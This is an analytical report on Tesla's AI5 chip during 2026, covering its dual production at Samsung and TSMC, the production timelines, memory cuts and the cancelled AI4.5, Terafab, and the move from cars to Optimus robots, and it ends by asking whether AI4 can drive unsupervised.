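Apple did this in 2015, when it bought the A9 processor for its iPhones from both Samsung and TSMC, which made it on different processes. The Samsung version measured 96 square millimetres and the TSMC version about 104. Both ran the same software, and Apple said their battery life differed by 2 to 3%. Tesla's goal is therefore realistic, although the two transistor types in AI5 differ more than those in the A9 did.

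### What the second foundry costs and brings

Musk said on the October 2025 earnings call that both companies would make AI5 in the United States and that Tesla wanted more chips than it needed (Webull, *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). A second supplier makes that surplus easier to get and protects Tesla if one factory has trouble. TweakTown also gives diversification as the reason. Tesla presumably gets better prices too, since each foundry knows the other can make the chip.

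Tesla can easily afford the extra masks. The main drawback is the extra engineering time, because Tesla has to finish two layouts, test two sets of samples and qualify two versions.

The three-month gap between the tape-outs adds a risk. At AI3's pace, TSMC's first samples would have come back in mid-August, a month after the news of Samsung's tape-out. If those samples revealed a fault in the shared logic, Samsung's version would already contain it, and Tesla would have to revise both. Waiting for TSMC's samples would have avoided this but delayed Samsung's version by at least a month, and by more if Tesla wanted to test them first.

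Samsung's $16.5 billion contract with Tesla dates from July 2025 and runs to the end of 2033. Musk called the sum a bare minimum. Samsung joined AI5 only after Musk announced the deal, so the contract can't have covered that chip at the time, though Basenor's *Tesla-Samsung AI5 Chip Hits Tape-Out at Taylor Fab on 2nm Process*, a blog post from a seller of Tesla accessories, describes it as a contract for AI5 and AI6. Neither company has said publicly whether Samsung's AI5 chips count towards the $16.5 billion.

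At an assumed price of $20,000 per wafer, the contract would pay for some 70 million chips before packaging, or more than 8 million a year. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 130 half-reticle chips, and around 86 of them would be good at the 65% yield used earlier, so each good chip would cost about $230. Tesla delivered 1.64 million vehicles in 2025. Even if the yield were half as good, the contract would be far too big for cars alone, so Tesla must have been counting on robots or data centres when it signed.

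### Whether the first samples worked

As of 5 December 2026, Tesla does not appear to have said that the first samples of either version have come back and run its software. The table shows when the samples would have arrived if AI5 had kept to AI3's timetable, which included one respin.

| | TSMC version | Samsung version |
|---|---|---|
| Process node | 3 nm | 2 nm |
| Tape-out | 15 April 2026, announced by Musk | by 13 July 2026, from an engineer's post |
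| First samples at AI3's pace | August 2026 | November 2026 |
| Qualified at AI3's pace | March 2027 | June 2027 |

Both versions should therefore exist by now, unless the newer processes are slower. They probably are, because they involve many more steps than AI3's 14-nanometre process. Design & Reuse, citing earlier reports, expected engineering samples in late 2026.

Musk's public remarks don't help much in judging AI5's progress. On the July earnings call (transcript in Tesla, 2026), he said AI5 was "making very good progress", but by then TSMC had had the design files for only three months and no samples were due.

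At AI3's pace, a fault that required an unplanned respin would add about seven months, four to revise the design and three to make and qualify the new version. Yet Tesla's production date for AI5 did not slip between July and December, and may have moved slightly earlier. This is indirect evidence that the TSMC samples had no serious unexpected faults, or that Tesla had already allowed for a respin. It is weak evidence, though, because Musk also kept an end-of-2026 production date in July 2025, when the design was nowhere near ready for it.

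### Working through the production dates

In April 2026, outside estimates of when volume production would start varied by about a year. TweakTown reported that industry experts expected it in late 2026 or early 2027, which would have left as little as eight months for manufacture, testing and qualification. TechNode's sources expected full-scale production in 2027, about a year after tape-out. Electrek estimated that volume production was more than a year away.

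Musk and Tesla were more consistent.

| When | Who | Milestone | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2025 | Musk | several hundred thousand boards in stock | mid-2027 |
| 22 July 2026 | Musk | production, "hopefully" | around the middle of 2027 |
| 21 October 2026 | Tesla | AI5 goes into Optimus | around April 2027 |
| 3 December 2026 | Musk | volume production | second quarter of 2027 |

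The October date comes from 胡. The December date appears in 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), 每日经济新闻's *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (2026) and Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

The tape-out came almost nine months after Musk called the design finished in July 2025. The second quarter of 2027 begins less than 12 months after the tape-out and ends more than 14 months after it, so volume production would start between 20 and 23 months after Musk's statement. The schedule from tape-out to volume production is tight but possible. It falls near the fast end of Electrek's range of 12 to 18 months and leaves room for one respin at the pace of AI3. A second respin would move the TSMC version to about October 2027.

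The tape-out came four months after December 2025, when Musk had promised AI5 would be in vehicles. Electrek's April article gives the delay as nearly two years, but that is the time since Musk made the promise.

The mid-2027 date has nominally held for a year, unlike earlier AI5 dates, but its meaning has changed. In November 2025 it referred to having several hundred thousand boards in stock beside the car lines. A year later it refers to the start of volume production, which comes well before Tesla could have that many boards. With 86 good chips per wafer, 300,000 boards with one chip each would take about 3,500 wafers. Advanced wafers spend three months or more in the factory, followed by packaging, testing and board assembly. If Tesla started 1,000 wafers a month from May 2027, it would have 300,000 boards around the end of the year.

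The date for cars has slipped by about six months, although the wording is still "mid-2027". According to Musk, this no longer matters much because the first chips are for Optimus and the cars don't need them right away.

Starting with robots also makes the new date easier to meet. According to 胡, Musk said in October that the Optimus line would need at least another year to reach 20,000 robots a week. In December he expected production at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, so Tesla may need very few chips in the spring. If it built 5,000 robots a month with one AI5 each, 58 wafers a month would be enough. Tesla has not said how many chips it would count as volume production, so it could meet the date with a small fraction of the chips the car lines would have needed.

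### Global Unichip and the queue for 3-nanometre wafers

At the end of November 2026, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper *Commercial Times* suggested that cars might not get AI5 in large numbers until 2028. *Tesla's AI5 Chip Goes to TSMC Affiliate GUC* (Faisal, 2026) cites the report via the research firm TrendForce. According to the newspaper, Global Unichip, a design company affiliated with TSMC, has won the AI5 project and has been developing the chip with TSMC on its 3-nanometre process.

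Companies like Global Unichip take a customer's logic and produce the layout for a particular TSMC process. They often then order the wafers and arrange the packaging and testing. Since the TSMC version taped out in April, Global Unichip can't have won the layout work in November. Either it did that work earlier and the newspaper has only now found out, or the new business is managing production.

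Faisal sees the arrangement as a change from AI4, which Tesla designed largely in-house, and suggests that Tesla wanted more certainty about delivery. If Global Unichip did the TSMC layout, that would help explain how Tesla finished two layouts three months apart. Musk's account of weekend work by Tesla's own engineers could also be true, since they would still have had to do the logic, most of the verification and perhaps the Samsung version.

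The newspaper's supply-chain sources said that large-scale use of AI5 in Tesla's cars may have to wait for additional capacity in 2028. TSMC allots each customer a share of its 3-nanometre wafers. Global Unichip expects a much larger share in 2027, but still not enough for its customers. It is likely to serve the big American cloud companies first, including Microsoft, and Google for its Axion server processors. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI also have their own AI chips on the same process.

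One AI5 for every vehicle Tesla delivered in 2025 would take about 1,600 wafers a month, a small share of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity, which most industry estimates put above 100,000 a month. The shortage the newspaper describes is therefore about Tesla's access to that capacity. A customer that buys through Global Unichip's allotment competes with Google and Microsoft for a much smaller number of wafers.

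None of this is a company announcement. Musk thanked TSMC and Samsung in April and again in July, when he also thanked the American memory maker Micron, but he did not mention Global Unichip either time. The capacity problem is plausible, given how many companies want the same process. The 2028 date also fits what Musk told shareholders in December. According to IT之家, he said that Tesla would move its cars to AI5 in a few years, though the reason he gave was the age of AI4's manufacturing process.

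Samsung's version does not depend on TSMC's capacity, so in principle it could fill the gap. But Samsung's foundry chief said in March that volume production of Tesla's next chip in Texas would start in the second half of 2027. If he meant AI5, the chips for the second quarter have to come from TSMC, where the shortage is. Samsung's yield is also uncertain. Design & Reuse carried a headline in November 2025 that put it at 55 to 60% for the 2-nanometre process, with no chip size given.

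TSMC's first AI5 chips may not come from Arizona, although TweakTown and Basenor name the plant there. TSMC's first Arizona factory makes 4-nanometre chips, and at the start of 2026 the company planned to start volume production at its 3-nanometre factory there in the second half of 2027. On that schedule, the earliest AI5 chips would have to come from Taiwan, as Musk said in July 2025.

Memory is scarce as well. In July, Musk thanked Micron for a "very significant allocation on reasonable terms" amid what he called "pretty insane pricing". The memory packages in the April photograph came from SK hynix, so Tesla apparently has at least two suppliers. Cutting AI5's memory from 144 to 72 gigabytes makes the same supply enough for twice as many chips. That may be the main reason for the cut, and it would do more for AI5's production in 2027 than a new chip factory could.

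### Terafab and Intel

Musk's answer to the shortage is Terafab, a very large chip plant that Tesla and SpaceX, his rocket company, plan to build in Grimes County, Texas. He told investors in July that without it Tesla would be "constrained in our ability to scale Optimus production", and he repeated the argument in December.

Whether he is right depends on how many robots Tesla builds. The Optimus line in California has a planned capacity of a million robots a year. At one AI5 per robot, it would need just under 1,000 wafers a month, less than 1% of TSMC's estimated 3-nanometre capacity. Tesla could probably buy that many, even with Google and Microsoft ahead of it. The second line, in Texas, has a long-term target of 10 million robots a year and would need nearly 10,000 wafers a month. The worry is reasonable at that scale, but Tesla is years away from reaching it.

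Terafab will come too late for AI5's first years. According to 凤凰网, Tesla expects the first test chips in June 2027 and volume production at the end of 2028, at least 18 months after AI5's. Musk described the timetable as lightning fast by the standards of chip factories, and it looks optimistic. An agreement with the Texas authorities gives a construction period from December 2026 to the end of December 2028, so the plant would have to be producing in volume just as construction ended. TSMC's first Arizona factory took about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production.

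The test chips in June 2027 would presumably come from a smaller research fab next to Tesla's car factory near Austin, because Terafab itself will still be in early construction then. Tesla broke ground on the research fab in April 2026 and plans to start commissioning its equipment in the first half of 2027. The fab will make masks, processors and memory, and package and test the chips, all in one building so that engineers can try new designs quickly. Tesla's second-quarter update, quoted in EVwire (2026), called the project early-stage but critical to "reliable long-term supply".

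Musk has put the research fab's capacity at perhaps a few thousand wafers a month. At the yield assumed above, 3,000 wafers a month would produce more than 250,000 good AI5 chips, enough for three million robots a year. A new factory run by a company that has never made advanced chips won't come close to that yield for a long time, and Tesla wants the fab for experiments. The fab could still shorten the wait for samples of later chips, which was four months for AI3.

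Intel is the partner with manufacturing experience. At the November 2025 shareholder meeting, Musk suggested talks with the company. Intel announced in April 2026 that it was joining Terafab, and two weeks later Musk said the plant would use Intel's 14A process, a 1.4-nanometre-class technology still in development. SpaceX's share prospectus in May described Terafab as being at a very early stage. It said that financial terms and rights to the technology were still unsettled, and that neither Tesla nor Intel had to stay in the project.

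Making AI5 on Intel's process would require a third layout, and Tesla hopes to have followed AI5 with AI6 by the time the plant opens. The process would suit AI7 better, since Musk has said AI7 will need different factories from AI5 and AI6.

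## From cars to robots: how AI5's purpose changed in 2026

Tesla announced AI5 as the next computer for its cars. In June 2024, Musk promised it for every new car and for Optimus. Around the November 2025 shareholder meeting, Tesla still listed vehicles first, saying the chip would go into "vehicles, robotics, training & data centers", as quoted by EVwire. In January 2026, Musk wrote that AI5 would "make the cars almost perfect and greatly enhance Optimus", according to Faisal. By late November, he was telling a car owner that the chip was going to Optimus and that cars would stay on AI4.

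### What Musk said about AI5 in cars

The plan changed in the spring. In March 2026, Outlook Business still described AI5 as a chip mainly for Optimus and robotaxis. In mid-April, Musk said it would go into Optimus and Tesla's supercomputer. A shareholder noticed the difference and asked on the 22 April earnings call whether Tesla had dropped AI5 from its plans for cars.

Musk replied that AI4 looked able to drive unsupervised far more safely than a human, so AI5 was "not immediately needed in the car". He said cars would switch at some point, once AI4 was so old that a factory was staying open only to make it. *FULL TRANSCRIPT* (Alvarez, 2026) gives the whole exchange.

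On 22 November, the owner of an AI3 car asked on X whether to wait for a model with AI5 before replacing it. Musk answered that AI5 was going to Optimus and that "Cars will remain at AI4", which he called enough for "superhuman driving". The same day, according to EconoTimes, he said the other early use of AI5 would be in Tesla's training clusters.

Eleven days later, at the shareholder meeting on 3 December, he said that Tesla would move its cars to AI5 in a few years because AI4's manufacturing process was getting old. IT之家's *马斯克：特斯拉AI4芯片潜力还没榨干* (2026) reports that AI6 and AI7 might follow.

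| Date | Where AI5 would go | What cars would use |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | all cars, Optimus | AI5 from about December 2025 |
| November 2025 | cars, robots, training, data centres | AI5 from mid-2027 |
| January 2026 | cars and Optimus | AI5 |
| 22 April 2026 | Optimus and data centres | AI4, then AI5 "at some point" |
| 22 November 2026 | Optimus and training clusters first | AI4, with no end date |
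| 3 December 2026 | Optimus first | AI4, then AI5 in a few years |

The November post conflicts with the April and December statements if "remain" means for good. Faisal read it that way and told readers that the chip was not coming to cars. That reading is probably too strong. Musk was answering someone who asked whether to put off buying a car, and "a few years" and "never" lead to the same advice. His April and December answers also agree with each other, since he said in both that the switch depends on the age of AI4's manufacturing process. Still, he put no time limit on the November statement, and anyone who read only that post would have got the wrong idea.

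The January and April statements conflict more seriously over whether the cars need AI5. In January, the chip was expected to make the cars "almost perfect", and Tesla planned to switch its assembly lines to it in mid-2027. In April, the cars were said not to need it. Both statements can be true, since a car that is already safer than a human could still improve, but Tesla no longer planned to switch the lines.

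Musk attributed the change to AI4's progress. Supply may also have mattered. AI5 will be scarce at first, and Tesla can sell cars with AI4, so it makes sense to give Optimus the new chip first. Optimus doesn't strictly need AI5 either. Tesla was already building the robot on its large production line in California by December, before AI5 had reached volume production, so those robots presumably run on AI4.

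### Memory prices and the cut to 72 gigabytes

Memory became a problem for Tesla at about the same time. According to a news report on LexisNexis, Musk warned in January 2026, after Tesla's fourth-quarter results, that a shortage of memory chips could hold back the company's plans. On the April call, he said demand was outgrowing supply in processors and "even more so in memory". *Tesla Scraps AI4.5 Self-Driving Chip as Memory Squeeze Bites* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Musk said in November that higher memory and storage prices had doubled the cost of AI4.

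The cause is the building of AI data centres. Their chips use stacked memory, which takes up far more factory capacity per gigabyte than ordinary memory. Memory makers earn more from stacked memory, so they have moved production lines to it, leaving less memory for phones, laptops and cars.

Around 1 October 2026, Musk announced that AI5 would have 72 gigabytes of memory. Sources differ widely on the earlier figure. Faisal gives about 96 gigabytes, and TweakTown's *Tesla AI5 AI chip taped out in partnership with Samsung and TSMC* gives up to 192. Faisal's article is from late November but does not mention the reduction to 72.

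Tesla most likely planned at first to give AI5 144 gigabytes of memory, nine times what an AI4 chip has and enough for the largest models that Musk had recommended AI5 for. It later cut the memory to half that of the design Musk originally promoted, though it may have planned on 96 gigabytes for a while in between.

Musk gave his clearest explanation in November, when he made a similar cut to the memory of AI4.5, a modest upgrade of AI4. He wrote that "RAM is super expensive" and that limited bandwidth made the larger amount hard to use anyway.

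Both reasons apply to AI5. At an assumed price of $10 per gigabyte, 144 gigabytes would cost $1,440 and 72 would cost $720, while the processor might cost a few hundred dollars. Memory would then be the most expensive part of the computer, and halving it would save more than any likely improvement in the foundries' yield. At the estimated bandwidth of 1,120 gigabytes per second, AI5 would need 64 milliseconds to read even 72 gigabytes once, which allows fewer than 16 passes per second. A robot that has to keep its balance needs a faster response than that, so the networks that control its movements have to be much smaller than even 72 gigabytes.

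With the cut to 72 gigabytes, a single AI5 can no longer run the 250-billion-parameter models that Musk had in mind in 2025, because at 4 bits per parameter that memory holds at most 144 billion parameters. The cut also leaves less room to keep several networks loaded at once, such as separate ones for walking, handling objects and speech. Models that fit should run as fast as before, provided Tesla keeps the same number of memory packages and only reduces the capacity of each.

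### AI4.5, from April to December 2026

Musk introduced the upgrade on the April call, using the names AI4.1 and AI4+. It would use a newer generation of memory and have 32 gigabytes per chip, or 64 for the two-chip computer. Arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth would each rise by about 10%. Samsung was making the changes, and Musk expected production around mid-2027, a date he repeated in July.

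On 22 November he announced the cut to 24 gigabytes per chip. On 2 December, The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Musk had decided to abandon AI4.5. According to Faisal's summary of the report, Tesla had switched the design to low-power LPDDR5X memory to save energy, but the chip then could not move data fast enough.

The table shows the plan at each stage, using Patel and Kostovic's bandwidth figure for AI4.

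| | AI4 | AI4.5 in April | AI4.5 in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory per chip | 16 GB | 32 GB | 24 GB |
| Memory per car | 32 GB | 64 GB | 48 GB |
| Bandwidth per chip | 224 GB/s | about 246 GB/s | 246 GB/s if unchanged |
| Time to read all the memory once | 71 ms | 130 ms | 98 ms |

The last row helps explain Musk's remark that 32 gigabytes would be hard to use. A network that filled the memory and used all its weights on each pass could run fewer than eight times a second. Cutting the capacity to 24 gigabytes saved money but could not make the chip read memory any faster. IT之家's *消息称因内存带宽问题，特斯拉取消AI4.5车载AI芯片* (2026) notes that the reduction did not seem to solve the underlying problem.

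The change of memory type probably made bandwidth worse. AI4's GDDR6 sends data very quickly over each connection. If AI4's 224 gigabytes per second come from 128 connections carrying 14 gigabits per second each, which would be ordinary for GDDR6, then LPDDR5X at 8.5 gigabits would supply only 137 gigabytes per second over the same connections. Even the fastest LPDDR5X, at 10.7 gigabits, would supply 171. To reach the April target of 246, Tesla would have needed roughly 45 to 80% more connections, and therefore new memory circuits along the edge of the chip. That is a lot of redesign for a 10% improvement. (AI5 uses the same kind of memory but has twelve packages of it, and Tesla designed the chip around them from the start.)

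Tesla has not confirmed the cancellation. *公开披露不足8个月，特斯拉AI4.5芯片项目被曝取消* (刘, 2026) reports that Tesla did not immediately respond to requests for comment and that Tesla China did not answer the newspaper's questions. The report of the cancellation relies on unnamed sources, but it is easy to believe because Musk had complained about bandwidth ten days earlier. After the shareholder meeting, IT之家 still treated the cancellation as uncertain.

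If it is true, the cars lose little computing speed, since AI4.5 would have been only about 10% faster, but they lose more in memory. Musk called AI4.5 a relatively modest improvement, though The Information's description of it as Tesla's next chip for full self-driving makes it sound like a bigger step.

Scrapping AI4.5 also frees memory for robots. Each car would have needed 48 gigabytes of LPDDR5X, so three cars would have used as much as two AI5 chips. At Tesla's 2025 delivery rate, AI4.5 would have used enough LPDDR5X each year for more than a million AI5 chips. Nobody has reported this as a reason for the decision, but Tesla was short of memory and would surely have noticed how much the decision freed.

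### Adapting AI5 or AI6 for cars

According to Faisal's summary, Tesla is now considering adapting AI5 or AI6 for cars but has not decided which chip to use or what to change. 快科技 also reports that the company might develop a simplified, lower-power version. Musk sounded more certain at the shareholder meeting a day after the report, where he named AI5 as the next chip for cars.

The existing designs draw enough power to reduce a car's driving range, especially in city traffic. Musk's comparisons with Nvidia imply an estimated 170 to 330 watts per AI5 chip, so a computer with two of them would draw 340 to 660 watts, or 180 to 500 more than the label rating of AI4's computer. A car at a steady 100 kilometres per hour needs about 15 kilowatts, and the extra power would add 1 to 3% to that. In city traffic, at an average of 30 kilometres per hour, the car may need only 3.6 kilowatts, and the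 increase would be 5 to 14%. Robotaxis, which rely most on the computer, would lose the most range because they do most of their driving in cities.

One solution is to run the same chip more slowly. The power a chip uses for switching is roughly proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage, and a slower clock allows a lower voltage. At 70% of the speed and 85% of the voltage, the chip would use 0.7 × 0.85² = 0.51 of the power. If a full-speed AI5 is ten times as fast as an AI4 chip, the slower one would still be seven times as fast. But Tesla would be paying for silicon and memory that it didn't fully use, which is presumably why its engineers are also considering a simpler chip.

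Musk says one AI5 has five times the computing power of the whole AI4 board, so a car could also use a single chip. But Tesla's earlier computers have a second chip for safety. With only one, Tesla would need another way to catch faulty calculations and to keep the car steering if the chip failed on a motorway. IT之家 reports that the car versions may need extra safeguards because safety requirements are stricter in cars. A factory robot can often just stop when something goes wrong, although a heavy one that falls over can also hurt people.

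It is odd that AI5 needs adapting for cars, since Musk spent almost two years presenting it as a car computer. The Information's sources, however, describe AI5 and AI6 as chips designed mainly for Optimus and data centres. Tesla may have given up some of what a car needs while finishing the design. Or the chip may always have suited a robot or a server better, and Musk may have promised it for cars before the engineering supported that. In June 2024 he expected it to draw as much as 800 watts, which would have been a heavy load for any car.

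At the pace of AI3, a simplified chip started in December 2026 would reach customers' cars around September 2029. That is roughly what "a few years" would mean, though Tesla could be quicker if it reused most of AI5's logic.

### What Tesla promised AI3 owners

Tesla previously sold AI3 cars as having everything they needed for autonomy, and some owners paid up to $15,000 for FSD because of that promise, according to Visconti's *The HW3 ghost*. Musk conceded in April 2026 that AI3 could not drive unsupervised, but said "we did think at one point it would have that".

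Tesla has offered owners who bought FSD a discounted trade-in or a retrofit with AI4. Musk said service centres would be too slow for the retrofits, so Tesla would have to set up "micro-factories", small production lines in major cities. He thought it would eventually make sense to convert every AI3 car, because they could then join the robotaxi fleet.

In the meantime, Tesla offered V14 Lite, a smaller version of AI4's software. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI software, called it a distilled version. Distillation means training a small network to reproduce the output of a large one, which usually keeps much of the ability at a fraction of the size. Elluswamy said it would have basically all the features of the full version, but drivers still have to supervise it. Electrek (2026) called it "a consolation prize" for people who had waited up to seven years. Tesla began releasing it in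 June. As of early December, Tesla had not clearly told Chinese owners of AI3 cars whether they would get a similar upgrade, according to 刘.

All of these offers depend on AI4 being enough. Owners who accept the trade-in or the retrofit end up with AI4, and if it also falls short, Tesla will face the same complaint from them again. The retrofit has also become more expensive because AI4 now costs twice as much.

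### The Cybercab and FSD v15

The Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi, has no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody in the car can take over from the computer. It runs on AI4, as Electrek had expected in January because AI5 would come too late. Tesla started production in April. By December the Cybercab was carrying passengers in Austin and Dallas, with Miami due the same month. Tesla also planned to sell a few to private buyers in December, at a starting price of $29,990 plus $299 a month for the driving software, according to 每日经济新闻.

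This is a more convincing sign of confidence in AI4 than anything Musk has posted. Tesla can ask Model Y drivers to keep supervising for as long as necessary, but a Cybercab is useless without unsupervised driving. The small numbers suggest some caution. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Musk said at the December meeting that Tesla's staff still move stuck cars remotely and that the software to let owners do so was unfinished.

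FSD v15 also runs on AI4. According to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD v15* (2026), Musk described it in April as the version for completely unsupervised driving in complex situations. He hoped to release it by the end of the year, and Tesla began sending it to North American customers on 21 November. Its model has about ten times as many parameters as v14's but still leaves enough of AI4 free to run Reality View, a new feature that draws the car's surroundings on the screen in real time.

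A tenfold increase on the same chip means that v14 cannot have come close to filling AI4's memory. If v15's weights fit into the 16 gigabytes of one AI4 chip at the same precision as before, v14's weights took up at most 1.6 gigabytes. v14 could have been somewhat larger if Tesla stored v15 with fewer bits per weight or spread it over both chips.

Tesla says that v15 handles critical safety situations 25 times as well as the previous version, according to 凤凰网. Faisal reports the claim as "25 times safer" and notes that Tesla has published no data to support it. These claims differ because a system could do 25 times better on difficult test scenes but have a much smaller advantage on the road, where most driving is easy and other drivers cause some crashes.

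### Is AI4 enough for unsupervised driving?

Electrek argued in January that the car's computer was not what held back unsupervised driving. That argument was wrong for AI3 but is much stronger for AI4, and Musk has since taken a similar position.

Musk's case for AI4 is that the software keeps improving on the same chip. At the December meeting he said that FSD had become about ten times as efficient on AI4 since the start of 2025. He said he had often thought the chip had reached its limit, but each time the engineers found a way to double its performance. He credits training, saying that the more computing power Tesla spends on training a network in its data centres, the more the network can do within the limits of the car. He was very confident, he said, that AI4 could become ten times as safe as a human driver, and eventually a hundred times.

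He did not say how he measured efficiency. But if the tenfold figure is even roughly right, Tesla's programmers have improved AI4 cars through software in under two years by about as much as AI5's hardware is supposed to improve on AI4's.

The reasons Tesla gave in April for the slow spread of its robotaxis also had little to do with computing power. Musk said the limiting factor was validation, the work of proving that the cars are safe in each new place. He said much of what held back wider use was a matter of convenience, because the cars were programmed to be so cautious that they got stuck. Some would not cross railway lines, and others waited at a red light that never changed.

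A faster chip would not shorten the validation. It might help with the stuck cars, because recognizing that a traffic light is broken takes some understanding of the situation, and larger networks tend to be better at that. Tesla's remedy was a model ten times as large, so network size seems to matter, but AI4 had room for the larger model.

The robotaxi service provides the best evidence that AI4 can drive without supervision. It had covered ten million driverless miles by December, in eight cities in Texas and Florida. Tesla's safety report lists no injuries and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists between 22 January and 18 October, according to 财闻's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026). These are the company's own figures. If no injury occurs in n miles, one can be 95% confident that the injury rate is below 3/n, so ten million miles without an injury would suggest fewer than one per 3.3 million miles.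 American drivers have roughly one injury crash per two million miles. The record would therefore support the claim that AI4 is safer than an average driver, at least on the streets where Tesla uses it. Showing that it is ten times as safe would take about 60 million miles without an injury. Deaths are much rarer, at about one per 80 million miles, so ten million miles is far too few to judge the risk of death.

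Critics point to Tesla's history of similar promises. Electrek wrote in August that Tesla was calling v15 a "step-change", just as it had v13 and v14. Musk said in April that v14.3 was the last piece of the puzzle for unsupervised driving, but added in the same answer that Tesla knew of major improvements to the software and should not expand on a very large scale without them. He also hoped for unsupervised driving in about a dozen states by the end of 2026, but in early December the service was running in two. He guessed unsupervised driving would reach customers' cars in the fourth quarter, but Tesla still requires those drivers to supervise.

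Musk also has a good commercial reason to say that AI4 is enough: buyers who expect a much better computer in a year or two may wait for it. Tesla was just as confident about AI3, so its confidence alone is weak evidence. The driverless miles are better evidence, because Tesla never ran a robotaxi service on AI3.

AI4 is most likely to run short of memory bandwidth. When Musk explained AI3's failure in April, he called bandwidth the "choke point" for transformers that produce their output one piece at a time. In November he said bandwidth also kept AI4.5, which was meant to be slightly faster than AI4, from making good use of 32 gigabytes. AI4 has more headroom than AI3, but Tesla has now used up a good part of it. If v15's weights fill 8 gigabytes, AI4 needs 36 milliseconds to read them all once. A model ten times as large would fill 80 gigabytes, which is more than AI4's two chips can hold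 together and slightly more than a single AI5 can hold since its memory was cut.

AI4 therefore looks good enough to drive unsupervised in places that Tesla has checked carefully, with staff available to rescue a stuck car. No one yet knows whether it is enough for a privately owned car on any road. Tesla can find out without AI5, by letting v15 drive unsupervised in customers' AI4 cars and publishing how often it crashes or needs help.
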